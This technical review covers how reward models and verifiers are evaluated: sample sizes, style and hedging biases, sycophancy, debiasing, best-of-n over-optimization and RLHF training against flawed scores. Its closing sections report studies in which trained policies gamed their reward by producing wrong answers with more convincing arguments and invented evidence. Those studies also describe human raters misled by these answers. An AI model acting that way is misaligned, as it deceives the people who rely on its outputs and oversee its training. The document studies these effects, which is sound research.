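Small tests can't separate similar scorers. Suppose one scorer has a true pairwise accuracy of 0.60 and another 0.65, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each scorer gets its own set of pairs, the number of pairs needed for each is

n = [1.96 √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 √(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35)]² / 0.05²,

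where p is 0.625, the average of the two accuracies. This comes to about 1,470. Testing both scorers on the same pairs usually takes fewer, because only the pairs on which one is right and the other wrong affect the comparison. If that happens on 20% of pairs, about 630 are enough, and if it happens on 40%, about 1,250. Checking that a single scorer with a true accuracy of 0.65 beats a fixed bar of 0.60 takes about 740.

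These figures assume independent pairs, such as one pair per question. A question with 16 correct and 16 wrong answers yields 256 pairs, but they all share that question's difficulties. If the developer uses ten pairs per question and the results within a question have a correlation of 0.3, the test needs about 5,400 pairs, from 540 questions, instead of 1,470. The simplest way to get a margin of error that accounts for this correlation is to resample whole questions at random many times and recalculate the result each time, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski do.

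Showing that a false positive rate is low also takes many wrong answers. Even if the scorer accepts none of them, the developer needs about 135 independent wrong answers to be 95% confident that the true rate is below the 2.2% in the example.

### Wrong answers in better formatting

An average can hide a scorer's dependence on presentation. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) includes an example with three descriptions of Schrödinger's cat. A reward model gave 4.48 to the correct one, which said that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the description false but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the false version raised the score to 4.66.

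RM-Bench turns this into a test with 1,327 prompts on chat, mathematics, code and safety. For the first three, GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong answer to each prompt. People checked the chat answers, while answer keys and unit tests settled mathematics and code. GPT-4o then rewrote every answer in plainer styles, so that each existed as a short version, a detailed version in plain text and a detailed version with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Comparing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine cells:

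| | Wrong answer short | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer short | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Right answer detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Right answer detailed and formatted | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In the hard cells, the wrong answer has the better presentation. A scorer that ignored style would do equally well in all nine. These are some of the 2024 results, as percentages:

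| Scorer | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 64.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

BTRM and SOLAR have almost the same average but opposite biases, since BTRM favors long, formatted answers and SOLAR favors plain ones. Skywork had the highest average, but in the hard cells it picked the right answer only 28.4% of the time in mathematics and 30.7% in code, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

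Scores have since risen. THU-KEG's *RM-Bench* repository lists 80.2% in the hard cells for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model used as a judge. Smaller reward models remain far below that. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports 60.0% for a 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model and 58.3% for InternLM2-7B. The original study reported 45.1% for InternLM2-7B, so the two studies evidently ran the test or averaged its results differently.

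A developer can build the same grid from their own answers by having a language model rewrite each one in several styles. The developer should then check the rewritten answers again, because rewriting can introduce or remove errors. Results for the hard cells should be reported separately for each subject, along with the false positive rate for well-presented wrong answers at the chosen threshold. Each cell also needs enough questions to give a precise estimate. RM-Bench has only 129 chat prompts, so an accuracy of 60% in a single chat cell has a margin of error of about eight points.

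A low hard score is a serious fault in any scorer used as a verifier, but not necessarily in a preference model, because a person might reasonably prefer a detailed answer with one mistake to a terse correct one.

### Removing the question or changing a number

A scorer can also go wrong by judging whether a solution looks sound without checking that it solves the problem. In the kennel example, 5 × 7 + 3 × 7 = 56 would be correct for a kennel with one dog of each breed, but the question describes five dogs.

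Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested for this by altering what the scorer saw. Their four scorers had learned from labels for correctness, so they were learned verifiers rather than preference models. In one test, the researchers deleted the question, had the scorer pick the best of several solutions and checked the picks against the answer key. In another, they showed the scorer a different question. The table gives the average percentage correct on four sets of mathematics problems:

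| Model that wrote the solutions | One solution, no scorer | Best pick, question shown | Best pick, question removed | Best pick, different question shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (16 solutions) | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B (8 solutions) | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |

The scorer improved the stronger model's result by 2.1 points when given the question and by 1.7 points without it. For the weaker model, the gains were 10.4 and 7.4 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from detecting flaws within a solution, which the scorer could do without the question.

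The paper's title overstates this a little. A worked solution usually repeats the numbers in the question, so a scorer can reconstruct much of the problem from it. The scorers also responded to mismatches between question and solution. Showing the wrong question eliminated the entire gain for the weaker model, and on GSM8K, replacing the numbers in the question changed the scores more than deleting the question did. A verifier should respond this way, because a solution to the original problem no longer fits the new one.

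When a question is altered, a change in a preference model's raw score is hard to interpret, because the alteration can shift the scores of all answers by an arbitrary constant. Comparing two answers to the same question avoids this, because the constant cancels. The original kennel needs 147 kilograms of food a week, and with a fourth German Shepherd it would need 182. A sound scorer should rank 147 above 182 for the original question and reverse the order for the altered one. If the order often fails to reverse across many such pairs, the scorer isn't checking answers against the question. A developer can generate these pairs automatically wherever a program can recalculate the answer.

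### Biases in leading reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) looked for known biases in five reward models. Four were at or near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, and the fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa, a small language model.

The old model and several newer ones had opposite length biases. For school mathematics problems, the researchers compared a wrong solution with a correct one of similar length, about 170 words, and then with a padded version of the correct one, about 480 words. The old model favored the padded solution. The newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, chose the wrong solution more often when the correct one was padded.

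Between two wrong answers, all five models favored the one stated directly over the one that began "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. A strict verifier would give an answer the same score with or without the hedge, since the hedge doesn't change whether the answer is right.

To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues used only questions that the reward model got right on its own, then added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B switched to the user's wrong answer in 24% of cases, its Llama-based counterpart in 31%, a model from the Allen Institute for AI in 58% and the old model in 63%. The order of multiple-choice options also affected scores in all five models.

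*Reward Auditor* (2025), a test for weaknesses in reward models, applies ten kinds of change, five to prompts and five to responses. It reports a statistically significant effect for all ten on both 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 models it covers. Statistical significance shows that an effect exists but gives little information about its size.

Fein and colleagues reduced some of these biases without retraining. For hedging, they took the average difference between a reward model's internal activations for hedged and direct answers as a "direction", then subtracted the activations' component along it before the model calculated its score. The method reduced length and hedging biases, and reduced option-order bias in three of the models, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than one point. It failed for sycophancy, because making a model less likely to agree with users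 who were wrong also made it less likely to agree with users who were right, or caused other losses.

### Corrections that move the problem

RM-Bench's easy, normal and hard scores help to show what a correction for style bias has changed in a scorer. The normal score measures how well the scorer detects errors when style is equal, and the gap between the easy and hard scores measures how strongly style affects its judgments. Closing that gap removes a bias, but the scorer has become better at recognizing correct answers only if its normal score also rises.

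*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compares several corrections to the reward model FsfairX. One subtracts a fixed penalty for each character. Another fits a curve of score against length and subtracts the fitted value. The paper's own method resets the few internal units most closely tied to length, bold type and similar features. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) instead changes how much each preference pair counts in training, and trains a new reward model from Gemma 2 9B. It tries a simple and a more detailed version of this method.

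| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, original | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 38.6 |
| FsfairX, fixed length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 22.8 |
| FsfairX, fitted length curve | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | −20.4 |
| FsfairX, units reset | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 | 39.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 45.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, simple reweighting | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 17.0 |
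| Gemma 2 9B, detailed reweighting | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 29.4 |

The fitted curve raised the hard score by 30 points but reversed the bias, so that FsfairX now favored short, plain answers. A paper that reported only the hard score would miss this reversal. Simple reweighting gained 14.2 points on hard and lost 14.0 on easy. This reduced the bias, shrinking the gap by more than half, but the normal score shows no improvement in detecting errors. Liu, Miao and colleagues edited the final layer of five reward models and raised their average hard score from 52.5% to 60.8%. Their main results leave out the easy and normal scores, so readers can't tell from them whether the edit reduced the bias, reversed it or improved error detection.

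Correcting for one feature of answers can also make another more common. Shinoda and colleagues used a reward model to choose training examples for a language model. Adding a length penalty shortened the language model's answers by about a fifth, but the number of exclamation marks per answer rose from 0.50 to 0.66.

The length penalty in the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, described earlier, did more harm. It made a small language model overconfident, and the share of open-ended trivia questions the model answered correctly fell from 56% to 41%, while its multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same. A developer who checked only answer length and multiple-choice results would have called the penalty a success.

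Lamparth and colleagues also retested the fitted length curve on five reward models. With all prompts pooled, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037, but within individual prompts the four newer models ended up favoring shorter answers, three of them more strongly than they had favored shorter or longer answers before. They also reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than moved it. They recommend using the corrected scorer to select answers or train a policy, then measuring correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy in the results.

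### Repeating the test when the policy changes

Passing these tests with one policy doesn't guarantee that a scorer will work with another. Lamparth and colleagues proved this for corrected reward models in a simplified mathematical setting. They constructed four starting policies for which a correction gives identical results on any fixed set of test answers, even if the testers know every answer's true quality. After training, one policy improves cleanly, one improves but picks up a new bias, one swaps the old bias for another without improving, and one gets worse because the correction went too far. The proof doesn't show how often this happens.

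Reward models respond to the writing styles of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each answer was of ten language models and compared this with its score. The correlations were weak on average, about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, for some combinations. Switching to a policy from another model family could therefore move answers above or below a score threshold with no change in their correctness.

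The share of accepted answers that are correct also depends on the policy. If the policy in the earlier example improved from 20% to 60% correct and the scorer's error rates stayed the same, that share would double to 80%. But a stronger policy's mistakes may be harder to detect. If the scorer caught only 17% of them, the lowest rate in the study of verifiers mentioned earlier, only 59% of accepted answers would be correct, slightly below the 60% the developer would get by accepting every answer.

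The developer should draw and label new answers whenever the policy, the prompt format or the mix of questions changes noticeably. Between full tests, labelling a random sample of accepted answers gives a direct estimate of the share that are correct. If the sample has 300 independent answers and the true share is 90%, the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points either way.

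## Using a scorer to pick one answer from many

A scorer that almost always prefers a correct answer to a wrong one can still pick a wrong answer almost every time it chooses from hundreds. Suppose that 20% of a policy's answers to a question are correct, 79% are plainly wrong, and 1% are wrong but so polished that the scorer rates them above all the others. The scorer ranks every correct answer above the plainly wrong ones. Given one correct and one wrong answer, it prefers the correct one 98.75% of the time, because only 1 in 80 wrong answers is polished.

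Best-of-n succeeds here if the n answers include at least one correct answer and no polished ones. The chance of drawing no polished answers is 0.99ⁿ, and the chance of drawing only plainly wrong ones is 0.79ⁿ, so the chance of success is 0.99ⁿ − 0.79ⁿ.

| Answers drawn (n) | 1 | 4 | 14 | 64 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the pick is correct | 20% | 57% | 83% | 53% | 5% |

Accuracy peaks at n = 14. By then the draws almost certainly include a correct answer, so drawing more mainly raises the chance of including a polished wrong answer, which is selected whenever it appears. The scorer's worst mistakes rarely come up in a single comparison, but best-of-n selects the highest-scoring answer, and those mistakes score highest.

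### Accepting or rejecting each answer

The calculation is simplest for a verifier that only accepts or rejects. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for choosing at random among the accepted answers. Let p be the share of the policy's answers that are correct, t the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts and f its false positive rate. One draw is both correct and accepted with probability a = pt, and it is accepted, correct or not, with probability s = pt + (1 − p)f. If finding no accepted answer counts as a failure, then

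chance of a correct pick = (a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)ⁿ].

The factor in brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer, which approaches 1 as n grows. The ratio a/s is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and it doesn't depend on n. Drawing more answers therefore makes it more likely that the verifier accepts one, but doesn't make an accepted answer more likely to be correct.

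In the example from the previous section, 20% of answers are correct and the verifier accepts 80% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. That gives a = 0.16, s = 0.40 and a ceiling of 40%. With four draws, the formula gives 34.8%. If the user picks an answer at random when the verifier rejects all four, this rises to about 36%. The table includes these random picks and adds a perfect verifier, which succeeds whenever at least one answer is correct.

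| Answers drawn (n) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier from the example | 20% | 28% | 36% | 39% | 40% |
| Perfect verifier | 20% | 36% | 59% | 83% | 97% |

With the imperfect verifier, drawing more than eight answers adds almost no benefit. No number of extra draws can make up for the verifier's false positives.

Real questions also differ in difficulty, which makes average success rates misleading. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer 96% of the time. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

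Suppose the 20% in the example is an average over two equally common kinds of question, one that the policy answers correctly 40% of the time and one that it never answers correctly. The ceiling is 64% on the solvable questions and zero on the others, for an average of 32%. On an unsolvable question, the verifier has a 30% chance of accepting a wrong answer with one draw, and a 99.7% chance of accepting at least one with 16 draws. Rejecting every answer would have been a useful warning that the question might be unsolvable, but with more draws the verifier is likely to accept one anyway.

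An answer that passes only after many failures is especially suspect. Suppose a stricter verifier accepts 80% of correct answers and only 1% of wrong ones. If the policy gets a question right 20% of the time, about 5% of the accepted answers are wrong, but if it gets the question right once in a thousand attempts, about 93% are wrong. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts rechecked answers to mathematics problems that a verifier had accepted and found that the share of wrong answers rose with the number of attempts needed to get one accepted.

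This limits how far many attempts by a weak model can replace a strong one. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests as verifiers and the extended tests as gold labels. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models failed the extended tests more often than those from stronger models. Several models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

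Iyengar reports what looks like the opposite. HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by a weak model, Vicuna-7B, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Both findings can hold because the stronger model writes far fewer wrong programs. If the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong model 85%, and the tests accepted every correct program, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with about 5% of the strong model's.

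### Picking the highest score

Most preference models return a graded score, and best-of-n takes the highest. The simplest way to analyze this is to treat the score as true quality plus an error that has nothing to do with quality:

S = V + X.

Suppose that V and X are independent and normally distributed, each with mean zero, and that r is the correlation between score and quality. For an answer with score S, the expected quality is r²S, so on average a share r² of any lead in score is real quality and the rest is error. The highest of n scores is expected to be m(n) standard deviations above the mean, where m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Since the standard deviation of the score is that of quality divided by r, the expected gain from best-of-n is

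gain = r × m(n),

measured in standard deviations of quality.

| Answers drawn (n) | 4 | 16 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain with a perfect scorer (r = 1) | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 3.24 |
| Gain with r = 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 1.25 | 1.62 |

A scorer with r = 0.5 would order a random pair of answers correctly only two-thirds of the time, yet it delivers half of the possible gain at every n. The gain keeps growing with n, but slowly, roughly as the square root of ln n. However, at r = 0.5 only a quarter of the winner's lead in score reflects better quality, so a developer who reports the winning scores will greatly overstate the improvement.

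This result depends on large errors being very rare, as in a normal distribution. In a heavy-tailed distribution they are much more common. Suppose the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x². The largest of 100 errors is then typically about 10, and the largest of 10,000 about 100. If quality is normally distributed, the best of 100 answers has a quality of about 2.5 and the best of 10,000 about 3.9, so the error soon determines which answer wins. Because the error is unrelated to quality, the winner's expected quality falls towards that of a random answer.

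Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version for answers that score above a threshold. If the score's error is independent of quality and has sufficiently heavier tails than quality does, the expected quality of these answers returns to the average as the threshold rises. If the error's tails are light enough and quality has no upper limit, expected quality keeps rising with the threshold.

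Kwa and colleagues also examined the score distributions of two open reward models. Scores from the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, were approximately normally distributed across 16,000 texts written by a language model, which suggests that its errors have light tails too. But the reassuring half of their result also requires errors to be independent of quality, and they add that real errors probably aren't.

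### Errors that depend on length or confidence

If a scorer rewards length or a confident tone, its error depends on those features of the answer. They may also be related to quality, in which case the assumption that the scorer's error is independent of quality fails.

As long as score and quality are jointly normal, the gain is still r × m(n), but r can now be negative. It is negative if the answers the scorer overrates most are bad enough to outweigh whatever it gets right. With r = −0.1, picking the best of 100 gives an answer that is on average a quarter of a standard deviation worse than a random one. Using such a scorer is already worse than picking at random when there are only two answers, so a small test would catch the problem.

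A scorer that helps at first and then does harm is harder to detect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. That rule works well enough for choosing among four answers of ordinary length, but when there are thousands, the top-scoring one may be an extremely long answer unlike any in the training data.

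Confidence can have the same effect. Fein and colleagues found that several leading reward models score a wrong answer higher when it is stated directly than when it is hedged. If a policy usually hedges when it is unsure but occasionally states a guess as fact, those guesses act like the 1% of polished answers in the opening example.

### Over-optimization in experiments

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurement of over-optimization. Collecting human judgments for every value of n would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model as the gold standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which went to train smaller reward models, called proxies. They then picked answers with each proxy and scored the picks with the gold model. As n grew, the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n it followed

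R = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

The quantity d measures how far selection moves the answers from the policy's usual ones. It grows slowly with n, from 0.8 at n = 4 to 2.4 at n = 1,000 and 3.2 at n = 60,000. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results up to n = 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000.

The αd term resembles the gain in the normal model, since both grow roughly as the square root of ln n. Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal errors can't produce the decline, which they attribute mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they lost less.

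The experiment's gold standard was itself a preference model, so the experiment measured only how far a proxy departs from the model that labelled its training data. A gold score that includes raters' mistakes could keep rising while the answers became less correct.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The best achievable gain grew in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, a quantity that is only 40% larger for 300,000 comparisons than for 600. For the smallest proxy, the plain logarithm fitted almost as well. The trend also held when random noise had changed a third of the labels, though mistakes that raters share aren't random in this way.

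In the original GSM8K experiments, Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy rose as their learned verifier chose from more solutions per math problem, up to about 400, and then began to fall. They suggested that a larger search was more likely to find wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. Frick and colleagues found over-optimization with many reward models on the short Python programs in PPE, even when the models chose from at most 32 answers.

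A scorer can also work well in one subject and poorly in another. Iyengar tested Weaver, a system that combines the scores of many reward models and judges, on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On the MATH-500 problems, picking the answer with the highest Weaver score gave 86% to 93% accuracy for n between 4 and 64, while choosing among the answers that LLM judges accepted gave about 81%. On GPQA's graduate-level science questions, picking by Weaver score gave about 43%, while choosing among the answers that a single judge call accepted gave 46% to 49%.

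### Why small tests don't predict large ones

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically why results at small n are a poor guide to results at large n. For a single question whose answers are either right or wrong, the paper shows that the accuracy of best-of-n depends only on p and the scorer's ROC curve. Different parts of the curve matter at different values of n.

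With two answers, the formula is

accuracy = p² + 2p(1 − p)A,

where A is pairwise accuracy, which equals the area under the ROC curve. If p = 0.2 and A = 0.8, best-of-2 is right 29.6% of the time. As n becomes very large, accuracy instead approaches

gp / (gp + 1 − p),

where g is the slope of the ROC curve at its start, the corner with the highest thresholds. The slope shows how much more likely a correct answer is than a wrong one to get a score near the very top. With p = 0.2, a slope of 2.67 gives the same 40% ceiling as before, and reaching 90% takes a slope of 36. (If some correct answers score higher than every wrong one, the limit is 100%.)

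For the scorer that overrates polished answers, A is 0.9875 but g is zero, because every answer at the top of its scale is wrong. Its accuracy therefore falls to zero as n grows. Pairwise accuracy, which most benchmarks report, determines the result for n = 2 but almost doesn't constrain it for n = 1,000.

Dorner and colleagues also show when over-optimization can occur. If higher-scored answers are never less likely to be correct, the ROC curve is concave, meaning it never gets steeper from left to right. Drawing more answers then can't lower accuracy, though it may stop raising it. Accuracy can fall only if, within some range of scores, higher-scored answers are wrong more often than lower-scored ones.

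In one test of the theory, a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote the answers and larger Qwen models scored them. On GSM8K, the 4-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter scorers gave the same accuracy when the number of answers to choose from, n, was small, but the larger scorer gave higher accuracy as n grew. A developer who tested only small n would have seen no reason to use the larger scorer. An accompanying proof shows that, for a scorer whose accuracy levels off below 100%, the results up to any fixed n are consistent with an eventual accuracy of either zero or 100%.

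### Choosing n

The labelled answers from the previous section are enough to choose n, provided that there are many answers per question. For a verifier that accepts or rejects, the formula gives the number of draws directly. Accuracy comes within a margin δ of the ceiling c = a/s once

n ≥ ln(δ/c) / ln(1 − s).

In the running example, c = 0.40 and s = 0.40, so eight draws bring accuracy within one percentage point of the ceiling. If the ceiling is too low, the developer needs a better verifier or policy. The first accepted answer is as likely to be correct as any other accepted answer, so the user can stop there instead of always making all eight draws. With no limit on draws, this would take 2.5 draws on average. On programming problems, Iyengar found that stopping early kept accuracy about the same and saved 5% to 25% of the budget.

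Because p varies between questions, the developer should apply the accuracy formula to each question, or at least to each group of questions of similar difficulty, and average the results. If the false positive rate also varies with difficulty, the developer should use a separate rate for each group.

For a graded score, it is safer to measure the whole curve. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) treats this curve, the accuracy of a verifier's choices at each n, as the thing to establish before setting a budget. With N labelled answers to a question, the developer ranks them from the lowest score to the highest and calculates

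accuracy at n = Σ yᵢ × C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where yᵢ is 1 if the answer in position i is correct and 0 otherwise, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Each term uses the chance that answer i has the highest score in a random group of n. The developer averages this over the questions and picks the smallest n whose accuracy is within the margin of error of the peak.

The curve only covers values of n up to N, the number of answers sampled per question, so n should not be set higher than N. The curve is least certain near n = N, because at that point each question contributes only its top-scoring answer. Someone who wants to pick from 256 answers in use should therefore test with more than 256 per question, even if that means testing fewer questions.

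Using a labelled pilot to choose a setup seems to work better than following rules of thumb. Iyengar's method fits its formulas to the pilot, typically with 32 answers per question, and then chooses which models to use, how many answers to draw and how much checking to do. On questions outside the pilot, its best version came within 0.65 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight in every setting. Fixed rules such as "use the strongest model" each lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

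### When to vote and when to abstain

Majority voting needs no scorer, since it returns the final answer that the policy gives most often. With enough draws, it is right on every question where the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one. It can still pick the correct answer when the policy is right just 20% of the time, if the wrong answers are scattered. But if the policy gives one wrong answer 25% of the time, majority voting will probably return that answer, and more draws make this more likely.

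*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew 10,000 solutions to each problem in a mathematics set and found many problems for which the policy reached the right answer too rarely for it to win a vote. Iyengar reports that on MATH, the accuracy of voting among Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers stays near 43%, although the draws eventually include a correct answer for 98% of the problems. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) points out that a strong verifier can find such rare correct answers. Voting is also little use for programs or essays, because two samples are rarely identical.

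The developer can compare voting with best-of-n on the same labelled answers and use whichever is right more often. A combination in which only accepted answers vote is also worth testing. In the running example, 16% of all draws are correct and accepted. Suppose one wrong answer makes up 25% of the draws. If the verifier accepts it 30% of the time, its accepted copies make up 7.5% of all draws, and the correct answer wins. If the verifier accepts it 80% of the time, they make up 20%, and the wrong answer wins. Cobbe and colleagues tried something similar with their graded scores. With 100 solutions, they got the best results when only the three to five highest-scoring ones voted.

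Voting among judges can fail in the same way. Iyengar found that at least six of eight LLM judges accepted a third of the wrong MATH-500 answers. Taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of one raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 5.2% and of correct ones by only 2.6%, so the extra calls helped very little. On GPQA, the extra calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points. More judge calls raise the ceiling only if they increase the ratio of accepted correct answers to accepted wrong ones.

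Abstaining is better when even the best available answer is too likely to be wrong. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −k and abstaining scores 0, returning an answer is better than abstaining only when its chance of being correct is above k/(1 + k). With the 40% ceiling, abstaining is therefore better than returning an accepted answer whenever k is above 2/3.

A penalty for mistakes also lowers the best n, because the questions still unanswered after several draws tend to be hard. In the earlier case where the policy can solve only half of the questions, if k is 0.4 and the user abstains when the verifier accepts nothing, the expected benefit is highest with three draws and 43% lower with 16.

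Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in programming. They scored a correct program as 1, subtracted a penalty for a wrong program that passed the tests, and gave zero when nothing passed. Even when computation didn't count against the score, the best number of attempts was often below 10. For weak models and large penalties, it could be zero.

If a wrong answer is no worse than no answer, abstaining can only lose correct answers. In Iyengar's example from SWE-bench Verified, a coding agent fixed the bug in a single attempt 32.5% of the time. Submitting the fix only if an LLM verifier scored it at least 0.5 lowered the success rate to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct fixes and the agent had no second attempt.

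## Training a model against a preference score or a verifier

Best-of-n doesn't change the policy, so a bad pick affects only one answer, but training does change it, so an error in the scorer can become a learned behavior that affects every answer.

Take the policy from the previous section, whose answers to one question are 20% correct, 79% plainly wrong and 1% wrong but polished. Suppose a preference model gives them scores of 1, 0 and 2. With the usual RLHF penalty for drifting from the starting model, weighted by β, the policy with the highest average reward on a single question has a known formula:

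π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where π₀(y) is the starting probability of answer y, r(y) is its score and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller β lets the policy move further from where it began.

| Penalty weight β | Before training | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 20% | 39% | 53% | 26% | 0.1% |
| Polished wrong answers | 1% | 5% | 19% | 72% | 99.9% |
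| Average score | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.70 | 2.00 |

The average score rises in every column, but the share of correct answers peaks at about 53% and then falls almost to zero. Real training approaches this optimum gradually, so training for longer has much the same effect as lowering β.

Best-of-n can also select only from answers the policy already produces. An answer with a one-in-a-million chance will almost never turn up in 100 draws, but training can reach it in small steps if each step raises the score a little. Because the policy uses the same parameters for every question, training that reinforces a style on one question tends to spread it to others.

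### Raters who approved more wrong answers

If a model's wrong answers get high scores but wouldn't convince a person, someone who reads a few will notice the problem. Training against a preference score may also make errors harder for people to see, which is a worse problem. The best-known test of this is by Wen and colleagues, whose distinction between correctness, human ratings and training scores appeared earlier.

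Their first task was reading comprehension. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, had to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argue for its choice. Three to five people, working without a time limit, provided the gold labels. The researchers trained one policy with a general reward model built from Arena votes and another with a task-specific reward model built from people's judgments of similar arguments. The second task was programming, with the two-test training score described earlier.

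Then people judged answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether each answer came from the policy before or after training. For reading comprehension, the team hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs and had ten minutes for each. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

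| | Reading, general reward model | Reading, task-specific reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in points | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Raters' false positive rate, before and after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three, so nearly all of the extra approval was undeserved. The false positive rates cover only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, which rules out a change in question difficulty as the explanation. With the task-specific reward model, raters choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than guessing.

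The raters put at least as much effort into checking the trained policy's outputs as the original policy's. On reading comprehension they used their full three minutes for both, and on programming they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Before training, the policy's arguments for wrong answers were often self-contradictory. After training, they were more consistent, and raters found their invented evidence more convincing. The wrong programs also became harder to read.

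Wen and colleagues also trained policies on the gold labels. Correctness improved, and the policies' wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed training scores caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### The missing stories

Three other researchers, who had planned to build on this work, found serious problems in its code. During training, the code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average story's length. For most questions, the part given to the policy didn't contain the answer. The reward models received none of the story, only the question, the two options and the policy's argument.

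Under those conditions the policy could do little better than guess, and the reward model couldn't detect wrong answers. Training could improve only how convincing the argument sounded. When the critics reran the original code, the policy converged on one letter, which it gave in about 98% of its answers.

They then repaired one of the three experiments, the one on reading comprehension with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to a policy that could read longer texts and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to about 50%.

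The repair changed several things at once, and a follow-up run only partly separates their effects. With the new policy and prompt but the story text missing again, accuracy was much lower, but it no longer fell as the score rose. So the missing text explains much of the lost accuracy, but it can't be the only reason the original policy didn't improve. The critics had a small computing budget and didn't identify the other reasons. They also didn't repeat the human ratings, so nobody knows whether people would have found the repaired policy's errors harder to spot.

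The original team replied that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may well do the same. They had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. They still describe the result as unintended deception, but grant that intention is a matter of degree.

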